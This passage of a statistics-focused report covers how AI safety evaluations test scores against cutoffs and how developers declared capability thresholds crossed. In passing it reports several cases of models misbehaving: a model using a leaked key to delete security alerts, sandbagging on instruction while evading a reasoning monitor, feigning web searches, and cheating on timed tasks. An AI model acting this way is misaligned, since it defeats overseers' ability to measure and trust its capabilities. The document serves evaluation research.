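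But a deterministic result can still depend on the analyst's choices. The dataset describes occupations in free text, and Bae used a set of rules to sort them into official categories. With labels that Bae had reviewed by hand, the ratio was 0.725, or 0.713 when the rules filled the gaps, both above the 0.7 cutoff. Bae reports this and concludes only that the association is weaker than in the official figures, which holds under every version. Another check changed up to 20% of the category labels at random, and the ratio stayed below 0.7 in all 100 trials. This check offers little reassurance because random errors generally weaken an association, which pushes the ratio further below the cutoff.

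The argument also does not apply to conclusions that go beyond the files. A claim about how NVIDIA's method treats sex and occupation would need several datasets generated by that method, since Bae's uncertainty bands reflect only resampling within one dataset. Comparisons with official surveys also depend on the surveys' own sampling error. When Bae extends the audit to six more countries, the number of flagged groups depends on which official source Bae uses. For India, it rises from 4 to 7 when a census replaces a labour survey. Anyone who picked the most extreme gap from all these comparisons and treated it as typical of the method would face the selection problem described above.

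Bae does include some inferential tests. In one, shuffling the sex labels 1,000 times gives p = 0.001 for an association between sex and occupation in the dataset. This supports the discovery claim that the association is not zero, but it is not evidence about whether the ratio is below 0.7. Bae also acknowledges that four conventional tests in a check of downstream effects are not corrected for multiple testing, and treats their null result as weak evidence.

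### Model wordings

A report's wording can claim too much even when its statistics are sound, and *Position* (2026), a paper about state-of-the-art claims in machine learning, argues that this happens often. A common form in safety reports would be "AUROC 0.72 (p < 0.001), above the 0.70 threshold". The p-value comes from a test against 0.50, but its placement suggests that it supports the claim that the AUROC is above 0.70.

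*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports 95% intervals that are not corrected for multiple testing. To avoid overstatement, it words a result "as a direction rather than as a finding" when the result rests only on an interval, with no p-value that passes the correction for its family. A team could apply a similar rule to cutoffs and use "exceeds" only for crossings supported by statistical inference.

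The wordings below use the numbers from the earlier table. The wording for an inferred crossing uses the detector that scored 0.80, because a score of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.04 does not support that inference.

| Statement | Wording |
|---|---|
| Observed crossing | "On the 160 prompts in the cyberattack cohort, detector 3 scored 0.72 for model B, above our cutoff of 0.70. Of the 120 cells we tested, 13 scored above the cutoff. We have not established that the true AUROC exceeds 0.70 in any of them." |
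| Inferred crossing | "For prompts like those in the cyberattack cohort, detector 5's true AUROC for model B exceeds 0.70 (measured 0.80, one-sided 95% lower bound 0.73). We chose this cell and the cutoff before collecting the data." |
| Discovery claim | "Detector 3 carries some signal about deception in model B (AUROC 0.72, compared with 0.50 for chance; p < 0.001 after correction for 120 cells). This test does not address whether its AUROC exceeds 0.70." |

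## How to test many cells against a cutoff

To infer that a detector's true AUROC exceeds 0.70, the team needs a test with a null value of 0.70 instead of 0.5. For each cell j, it computes

T_j = (estimate_j − cutoff_j) / SE_j.

A score of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04 gives T = 2.5. The cutoffs can differ between cells, so one family could include detectors with an AUROC cutoff of 0.70 and refusal rates with a cutoff of 95%.

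### Why shuffling does not work here

Shuffling the labels simulates a detector with no signal, rather than one exactly at the 0.70 cutoff. If the team used shuffled labels as the null distribution for a single cell with 80 honest and 80 deceptive prompts, then more than 90% of the time the team would wrongly conclude that a detector with a true AUROC of 0.65 exceeds 0.70.

The team can use the bootstrap described earlier instead. Because the claim is one-sided, the team records the largest upward error in each draw:

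max over j of (resampled estimate_j − original estimate_j) / resampled SE_j.

The critical value c is the 95th percentile of these maxima. With large samples, the team can also calculate c from a normal approximation, as Hothorn and colleagues do.

The null hypothesis for a cell covers every true value up to 0.70, but the team only needs to consider 0.70 itself. If θ_j is the true value, then

T_j = (estimate_j − θ_j)/SE_j + (θ_j − cutoff_j)/SE_j.

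When θ_j is at or below the cutoff, the last term is zero or negative, so the team can falsely reject only if that cell's chance error exceeds c standard errors. The largest chance error in the table, measured in standard errors, exceeds c at most 5% of the time, so the test has strong control to the extent that the bootstrap or normal approximation is accurate.

### Claiming that particular cells exceed the cutoff

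A statistic of 2.5 (p = 0.006) passes the one-sided test for a single cell named in advance, where the critical value is 1.645. It fails the max-T test for 120 independent cells, where the critical value is 3.33. If all 120 detectors had a true AUROC of exactly 0.70, at least one would score 0.80 or higher in about 53% of evaluations. A detector picked from the table needs an AUROC of 0.833 to pass.

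The correction reduces statistical power. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would pass about 80% of the time if the team tested it alone, but only 20% of the time as part of the family of 120. Restoring the 80% pass rate would take about 2.8 times as many prompts.

Overlap between cells lowers the critical value less than testing fewer cells does. If the six diagnostics were identical, the critical value would fall to 2.80, which is still above 2.5. With a registered list of five independent cells, the critical value would be 2.32, and the score of 0.80 would pass with an adjusted p-value of 0.03.

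### Claiming that every cell is below the cutoff

Suppose an outside evaluator wants to show that none of the 120 detectors reaches 0.70. The null hypothesis is now that at least one of them does. The evaluator tests each cell at 5%, without correction, by checking whether its score is more than 1.645 standard errors below 0.70, and makes the claim only if all 120 cells pass. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test.

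If the null is true, some cell k has a true value of 0.70 or more. The evaluator makes the false claim only if every cell passes, including cell k. Cell k passes at most 5% of the time, so the false claim occurs at most that often. This holds for any number of cells and any correlation between them.

Berger proved this result for quality control in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* (1980), a report he published as a journal article in 1982. His example was upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The method is very simple, but Berger could not find it in the literature. He also proved that, under mild conditions, the error rate can come as close to 5% as one likes. The worst case is when one property is exactly at its standard and all the others are far better than theirs. Requiring every cell to pass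 therefore doesn't justify testing each cell at a more lenient level than 5%.

Max-T, by contrast, supports a claim as soon as any one cell passes. It is a type of union–intersection test, a name that is easy to confuse with the name of Berger's method. In Berger and Senn (2014), *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn's “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, Berger corrects blog commenters who had swapped the two names and points out that only the union–intersection method needs individual tests at levels below α.

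| Claim | Null hypothesis | Critical value, 120 independent cells |
|---|---|---|
| One cell, named in advance, is above the cutoff | That cell is at or below it | 1.645 |
| The cells on a list chosen from the results are above it | Each cell has its own null | 3.33 |
| Every cell is above it | At least one cell is at or below it | 1.645, in every cell |
| The cells on a list chosen from the results are below it | Each cell has its own null | 3.33 |
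| Every cell is below it | At least one cell is at or above it | 1.645, in every cell |

An intersection–union test loses power when there are many cells. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 5% of prompts in each of 20 independent cells. An exact test at the 5% level needs at least 59 prompts per cell, and with 59 it allows no harmful answers. If the true rate is 1% in every cell, a given cell passes 55% of the time, but all 20 pass only about 7 times in a million. With 300 prompts per cell, the test allows up to eight harmful answers in each, and all 20 cells pass about 93% of the time. Positive correlation between cells reduces the loss of power because the cells then tend to pass or fail together.

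Berger's report shows that, under certain conditions, the simple method is at least as powerful as any other test in which better results can never turn a pass into a fail. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, constructed an intersection–union test that is always more powerful than the standard likelihood ratio test with the same error rate. Where Berger's conditions hold, any test more powerful than the simple method could pass a model and then fail it after one of its scores improved, which a developer or regulator would find hard to accept.

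### Models that must meet two cutoffs

Some claims need both kinds of test. Westphal, Zapf and Brannath (2020), in *A Multiple Testing Framework for Diagnostic Accuracy Studies with Co-Primary Endpoints*, consider medical diagnosis models that must exceed one cutoff for sensitivity, the share of sick patients they detect, and another for specificity, the share of healthy patients they clear. A developer tests several candidate models on the same patients and hopes at least one will exceed both cutoffs.

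Within each model, both measures must pass, so the model's statistic is the smaller of its two:

T_m = min(T_m for sensitivity, T_m for specificity).

Success by any one model would support a claim, so Westphal and colleagues compare each model's T_m with a max-T critical value calculated from a multivariate normal distribution. For each model, they use the correlations of whichever measure is closer to its cutoff, because that measure decides whether the model passes. A safety team could use the same design to choose among jailbreak detectors that must catch most attacks and rarely block harmless prompts.

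Westphal and colleagues compared testing several promising models with the usual advice, which is to pick one model on validation data and test only that one, so that no correction is needed. Their simulations trained 200 models at a time and evaluated the selected ones on 400 or 800 cases. Testing several models increased power by up to 30%, even after correction, because the model that does best on a small validation set is often not the best one. The error rate stayed below the intended 2.5%.

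The method did much worse in deliberately unfavourable simulations. With 20 models, cutoffs of 0.9 and 200 patients, only 40 of them sick, the error rate was close to 14% instead of 2.5%. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 0.9 passes if it classifies all 40 sick patients correctly, which happens 1.5% of the time. Bonferroni's method would allow each model an error rate of only 0.125%. With fewer than 64 sick patients, an exact binomial test at that level could not pass any model.

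In this worst case, every model has one measure exactly at its cutoff and the other perfect, which is unlikely in practice. When the true values were spread slightly below the cutoff, in steps of 0.1 percentage points, the error rate reached its target at about 1,800 patients instead of 20,000. Still, cutoffs near 0 or 1 are common in safety work because acceptable failure rates are low, so small cells need exact tests.

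### Which null hypothesis suits a safety claim

The choice of null hypothesis determines whether weak evidence works for or against the model. For example, a model might have a true rate of harmful answers of 20% in a cell where the limit is 5% and the evaluator has only 10 prompts.

If the null hypothesis is that the model is within the limit ("safe until shown dangerous"), an exact test at the 5% level needs at least three harmful answers to reject it, which happens 32% of the time. After Bonferroni correction for 120 cells, the test needs at least five, and the chance of detecting the hazard falls to 3%. A developer can reduce the chance of an adverse finding further by running fewer prompts.

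If the null is that the model's rate is at or above the limit ("dangerous until shown safe"), 10 prompts are too few to clear the cell. Even with no harmful answers, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 26%. The developer therefore has a reason to collect the additional data needed to clear the cell.

This second null also has drawbacks. Safe models will sometimes fail the test, as in the example with 59 prompts, and very low limits may be impossible to verify. To show that a failure occurs less than once in a million prompts, a developer would need about three million prompts without a failure.

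Correction can also protect the public under this null. Suppose only some of a model's 20 cells pass, and the developer asks to release it for those uses. If every cell's true rate is exactly at the limit and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one cell passes wrongly is up to 64%. Clearing a selection of cells therefore requires a corrected test, unlike clearing all 20 together.

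Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, objects to settling such questions with significance tests. He argues that declaring two drugs equivalent is a decision, so the analyst should compare the expected losses of each option. Applied to a model release, if missing a hazard would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should delay whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds about 1%. This approach makes explicit the unequal losses that a choice of null leaves implicit. But it requires a prior probability and a figure for each loss, and developers and regulators may disagree about both. They can more easily agree in advance on a fixed null and error rate.

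### Upper limits when no failures occur

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, use the cautious null to check an evaluator for errors. The evaluator is supposed to detect faults in the 24 components of a simulated decision policy. The policy's own choices determine which situations arise, so some components produce too little data to evaluate, and their protocol does not score them. Twenty components had enough data in at least one of three demand settings.

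When no faults were present, the evaluator wrongly flagged none of the 20. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the false-flag rate is the value p at which 20 clean results would occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

Zhu and Chang set a tolerance of 0.20 before the test, so they record the result as "SAFETY CONFIRMED". They state that this does not mean zero risk. The data are compatible with a rate as high as one in seven, and a tolerance of 0.10 would have required at least 29 components without a false flag. A single false flag among the 20 would have raised the upper limit to 0.216 and failed the test.

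They also report no false flags in 54 combinations of component and demand setting, which gives an upper limit of 0.054 on the false-flag rate. They treat this limit as descriptive. The 54 combinations reuse the same 20 components, so they provide less information than 54 independent ones would. Neither limit covers the four components that the protocol never scored.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set a much lower limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They mostly predict a model's behaviour by having it answer conversations from an earlier model's users. But one of their registered hypotheses is that, in real ChatGPT traffic after release, no new type of misaligned behaviour occurs at or above the smallest rate their audit could reliably detect.

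They assumed that the audit would find any new type that appears at least 10 times in the sample of about 700,000 responses. They also assumed that there were at most 10 new types, and divided the 5% error level among them. The detectable rate θ* is then the smallest rate that satisfies

P( fewer than 10 occurrences in 700,000 ) ≤ 0.05/10.

This gives θ* = 0.00286%, at which a behaviour would appear 20 times on average. The audit found no new type, which supports the hypothesis if the assumptions hold.

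The claim that no type reaches the limit did not need this correction. If one type did reach it, the researchers could make the claim only by missing that type. At an uncorrected 5%, the detectable rate would have been about 0.00224%, and the researchers would not have needed to assume a maximum number of types. The division by 10 supports a stronger guarantee, that the audit finds every new type above the limit. That guarantee would matter if the audit had found some types and the researchers wanted to call their list complete.

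The detectable rate depends much more on the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears 10 times. If the audit needed 100 occurrences, the rate would be about 0.018%, more than six times as high. Williams and colleagues have one piece of evidence about the audit's sensitivity, a retrospective test on simulated traffic in which it found "calculator hacking", where GPT-5.1 used a browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. They describe this as relatively common, so the test is little evidence of how well the audit finds behaviours near the detection limit. They also warn that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

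### Equivalence and non-inferiority

Evaluators often want to show that a measure has stayed about the same, such as a model's refusal rate on harmful requests after an update. A non-significant difference does not prove this. Wellek and Blettner make this point about medical treatments in *Establishing equivalence or non-inferiority in clinical trials*.

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference that would not matter. Suppose the team chooses 2 percentage points before it sees the data. The null is that the true difference is at least 2 points in either direction. The team tests whether the difference is above −2 and whether it is below +2, each at the 5% level, and claims equivalence only if both results are significant. This is an intersection–union test, so it needs no multiple-testing correction. In this simple case, it gives the same answer as checking whether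 the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2.

| Measured difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference | Equivalent within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −2.4 to 3.4 | −2.0 to 3.0 | No | No |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 to 1.7 | −0.5 to 1.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The first row is inconclusive, and reporting it as "no significant change" would mislead readers. In the last row, the refusal rate has changed, but by too little to matter.

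Drug regulators use this kind of test for generic medicines. In the United States, the 90% interval for the ratio of average drug levels must lie between 80% and 125%. *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* (Berger and Hsu, 1996) shows that a 5% test does not always correspond to a 90% interval, and that assuming it does has led to incorrect statistical practice. For an unusual statistic, the team should therefore run the two tests directly.

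Zhu and Chang planted faults in two ways and tested whether the planting method affected detection, after adjusting for how much of the policy's activity each fault touched. The odds ratio had a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.04. The difference was not significant, because the interval contains 1, but the interval also extends below their equivalence range of 0.5 to 2.0, so they conclude that the data do not establish equivalence on this measure.

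Safety teams usually care only about changes in one direction. They then need just one of the two tests, the non-inferiority test, which checks that a new model is not worse than the old one by more than the margin. To claim this for all 120 cells at once, the team tests each cell at 5% and requires all of them to pass.

### A gate made of six tests

*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) uses an intersection–union test to audit activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. It tests whether a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, works better than random vectors that disturb the model's other outputs as much. It compares the vector with three families of random vectors on two statistics, the average effect and the effect on the items that responded worst. The vector passes only if it beats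 all three families on both statistics.

Since all six comparisons must pass, testing each at 1% would keep the error rate at or below 1%. Luo and colleagues also applied Holm's method across the three families for each statistic, which makes the gate stricter than necessary. With 100 random vectors per family, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101 = 0.0099, just under the 1% level. Holm's method triples it to 0.0297, so no steering vector could have passed. They therefore increased the number of random vectors per family to 320.

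The final result would have been the same without the correction. On the average effect, the steering vector beat two families but not the third, where the p-value of 0.0156 was too high even before correction. On the worst-responding items, it beat none of the three, with adjusted p-values between 0.79 and 0.97.

A failed gate is hard to interpret, because a real effect can fail it if just one of the tests has low power. Luo and colleagues do not know how much power the test on the worst-responding items has. They ran the gate on four other combinations of model and behaviour to check that passing was possible, and three passed. They state that failing the gate does not show that a steering vector is equivalent to a random one.

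They also combine an ordinary test with a non-inferiority test. A vector that makes a model contradict everyone would correct mistaken users but mislead users who were right. They therefore require the rate of correct answers to rise when the user is wrong, and to fall by less than 10 points when the user is right. Human raters judged the answers about 64 facts. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the rate rose by 17.2 points with mistaken users (99% lower bound 4.7) and by 3.1 points with users who were right (lower bound −6.3), so it met both requirements. Qwen3-14B met the second requirement but failed the first, because its rise of 1.6 points with mistaken users had a lower bound of −9.4.

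## How developers and evaluators declare capability thresholds crossed

AI developers promise to strengthen safeguards once a model becomes able to cause severe harm, so they have to decide when a model has reached that point. They mostly rely on observed scores, expert judgement and precaution rather than testing a numerical cutoff with a stated error rate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. It defines them in words. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out novel attacks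 on hardened targets given only a general goal. Someone has to judge how many systems count as "many", because a benchmark score can't determine that. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

### Three cutoffs and a precaution

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model "hits 'high'". Altman claimed an inferred crossing, whereas OpenAI claimed only a possible one in the system card.

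OpenAI found that past severe cyberattacks all required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently. It chose one benchmark for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the cutoffs on all three. OpenAI calls this "necessary but not sufficient" for its High capability threshold, partly because the simulated networks are easier to attack than hardened ones. The security company Irregular also tested the model, which solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks.

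Requiring a pass on every benchmark resembles the intersection–union test, but here a failure matters more than a pass. Earlier models fell short on at least one benchmark, and after reviewing this and other evidence, OpenAI decided they were not High. If a truly High model must exceed all three cutoffs, each benchmark is another chance for it to score too low by luck. Suppose its true scores are 1.645 standard errors above the cutoffs, so it misses any given cutoff 5% of the time. With three independent benchmarks, a rule that clears any model with a low score would wrongly clear this one 14% of the time. If its true scores were exactly at the cutoffs, the rule would clear it 87.5% of the time. To limit wrongful clearance to 5%, a developer would need to correct for the three tests, clearing a model only if at least one score is significantly below its cutoff at the 0.05/3 = 0.0167 level.

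On CVE-Bench, the benchmark for consistency, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OpenAI had judged not consistent enough to be High, scored 87%. Each score comes from three attempts at each of 34 tasks. Even if all 102 attempts per model were independent, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, so chance could easily have reversed the order of the two models.

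### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical threshold in two steps. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model meets the threshold.

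Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes demonstrations that are better evidence. In one, experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that lacked some security features, and 12 hours later it had one for the official release. In a separate test, it gained elevated privileges on a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

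These attacks prove that Astra can produce such exploits. It takes expert judgement to conclude from two targets and some benchmarks that it can do so for "many" systems. Irregular reported successful attacks that used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in Irregular's tests. Evaluators could accept every demonstration and still disagree about whether Astra is Critical because they interpret the threshold differently, and a confidence interval would not resolve that disagreement.

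There is much less doubt that Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another Irregular test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. If the challenges are independent, that difference is 5.7 standard errors, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 120 tests. This supports the discovery claim that the models differ, but does not show where either stands relative to the Critical threshold.

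OpenAI also treats Astra as High in biology, as a precaution, because it passed three of four cutoffs. Three of four would not have been enough under the rule for GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber benchmarks, which required passing every one. The cutoffs are estimates. On TroubleshootingBench, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the cutoff of 36.4% is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. Even if these experts are a random sample of their field, there is a 7% chance that all 12 are below the field's 80th percentile. Astra scored 48%, so a somewhat higher cutoff would not have changed the result.

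### Anthropic's overall assessments

Anthropic took a similar precaution in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the third level in its safety policy. According to its *System card* (2025), Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to require those safeguards. Under the version of the policy it adopted in February 2026, Anthropic puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. *Section 2*, a summary of the first evaluation under that policy, notes that this assessment involves judgement calls because Claude Mythos Preview had reached the top of the scale on many tests.

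In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. It also concludes that Opus 5 has not crossed the threshold for dramatically accelerating AI research. The model's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to replacing its own researchers and engineers.

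Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide gradual change. If five successive models each improve by 2 points and the tests cannot detect a difference smaller than 5, every new model looks comparable to the one before, but the fifth is 10 points better than the starting point. A comparison with a fixed reference model would reveal the total change.

Greater uncertainty alone can also change an assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour from very low to low for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Under a null hypothesis that models are safe until shown dangerous, the same uncertainty would have made the higher estimate harder to justify.

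| Decision | Conclusion | Basis | How the developer combined results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber High | Cannot rule it out | Observed crossings and precaution | A pass on all three benchmarks was necessary |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber Critical, August | Cannot rule it out | Preliminary tests, expert judgement and precaution | Overall judgement |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber Critical, September | Meets it | Working exploits, benchmarks and expert judgement | Overall judgement |
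| GPT-6 Astra, biology High | Treated as High | Observed crossings and precaution | Passes on three of four tests |
| Claude Opus 5, CB-1 and CB-2 | Treated as CB-1, not CB-2 | Expert judgement | Overall judgement |
| Claude Opus 5, AI research | Has not crossed it | Comparison with Mythos 5 and with staff | Overall judgement |

### One success and a success rate

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model had completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs. In May, a later checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

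One valid success proves that a model can finish the attack, because a model that cannot finish it has a success rate of zero and will never succeed by luck. An existence claim like this therefore needs no correction for multiple testing, however many runs and scenarios the evaluators try.

The success still has to be valid. In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex triggered security alerts that blocked it from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and completed the task. OpenAI had exposed the key by mistake, and the model no longer succeeded after OpenAI fixed this. The first run showed that the model could exploit a leaked key, but not that it could evade the intended defences.

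A claim about how often a model succeeds needs a confidence interval. For 3 successes in 10 independent runs, the exact 95% interval for the true rate is 7% to 65%, and for 6 in 10 it is 26% to 88%. Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates in small samples, gives p ≈ 0.37 for the difference between AISI's two checkpoints. The later checkpoint would have needed 9 successes in 10 for p < 0.05. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, a normal approximation gives about 42 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

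Benchmarks that report only whether a model ever succeeded lose this information. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 56% of the time. One success in 16 is compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 30%. A model that fails all 16 could have a true rate as high as 17% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

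Low success rates might explain why GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two Cyber Range scenarios that both GPT-5.2 models failed and GPT-5.3-Codex passed. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8. Five were passed only by GPT-5.3-Codex and one only by GPT-5.2-Codex, which gives p = 0.22 in an exact McNemar test. The results do not establish that GPT-5.3-Codex has a higher pass rate than GPT-5.2-Codex on networks of this kind, even though it passed three scenarios that none of the earlier models had.

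The threat determines whether a model's ability to succeed at least once matters more than its success rate. An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only one success, so the more relevant figure is that Astra solved 9 of the 10 CyScenarioBench challenges at least once. An attacker who must avoid detection needs a model that rarely fails, so Astra's average success rate of 59% is more relevant.

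### When the scoring rule moves the result

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. Counting cheating as success rather than failure raises the estimate.

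Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about one working week. GPT-5.6 Sol would cross that cutoff under two of the three scoring rules. Correcting for multiple testing would widen the interval around each estimate, but it would not determine whether a run with cheating counts as a success. More data would make each estimate more precise, but the three would remain far apart. Correction can account for a team reporting the most striking of several noisy measures of the same quantity, whereas these scoring rules measure different quantities.

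Whether cheating should count as failure depends on what the cutoff is for. If the developer wants to know how much work a model can do honestly, it should. If the concern is that a model might break into systems by unexpected routes, some forms of cheating demonstrate the dangerous ability. Benchmarks differ on this. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but recalled another and used it to take control of the program. ExploitBench gives full credit for this, but ExploitGym, another benchmark in the same system card, counts only attacks through the intended flaw.

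Refusals had a similar effect on one of Astra's four biology tests, which has 60 multiple-choice questions and a cutoff of 80%. Astra scored 63%, or 90% if refusals count as successes. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model trained to refuse may still be able to answer correctly. The scores correspond to 38 and 54 successes out of 60, so the result depended on how 16 refusals were counted. Leaving them out would give 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the cutoff.

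The 63% score is significantly below the cutoff (p ≈ 0.002) and would remain so after a Bonferroni correction for all four tests. A team that counted refusals as failures could therefore report, with apparently strong statistical support, that Astra was below the cutoff. It would also record passes on two of the four tests instead of three.

Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, could lower a score in a way that is harder to adjust for. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. This experiment does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but a confidence interval around a low score would not account for that possibility.

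A team unsure which scoring rule is right can claim a crossing if the result is significantly above the cutoff under every rule. Each test can then use the 5% level without correction, by the intersection–union argument. A team taking precautions could instead apply safeguards as soon as the result crosses the cutoff under any plausible rule.

### Acting before the evidence is significant

The main argument for precaution is that collecting enough evidence takes time. OpenAI announced stricter controls for Astra 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. If it had waited, more of its internal work would have been under weaker controls during those weeks. A precautionary decision is also easier to reverse than the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI notes, for example, that laboratory studies of how much its models help people may eventually change its High classification in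 biology.

Precaution also has drawbacks. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. "Cannot rule out" may also stop distinguishing between models, because small tests rule out very little, and a test on which every model gets a near-perfect score cannot rule out danger in any of them. OpenAI already treats its recent models as High in biology, so that label alone doesn't show whether the danger has grown from one model to the next.

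Stated error rates matter most when a developer decides that a model has not crossed a threshold, because a mistake then leaves the public with weaker protection. In a test on 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, Astra scored 78%, which OpenAI reports as below its cutoff for High in AI self-improvement. If this means Astra solved 32 of the 41, the exact 95% interval runs from 62% to 89%. This test alone would rule out a crossing only if the cutoff were above that range. OpenAI also considered other tests but does not give an error rate for the combined decision.

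In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi agrees with Anthropic's decision to release that model under ASL-3 but argues that the process behind it "is breaking down" and may not give the right answer for later models. To make their processes easier to check without giving up precaution, developers could apply safeguards as soon as a crossing seems plausible and remove them only after a test with a stated chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. They could also publish the number of successes in each scenario, because "pass" can mean 1 success in 16 attempts or success in all 16.
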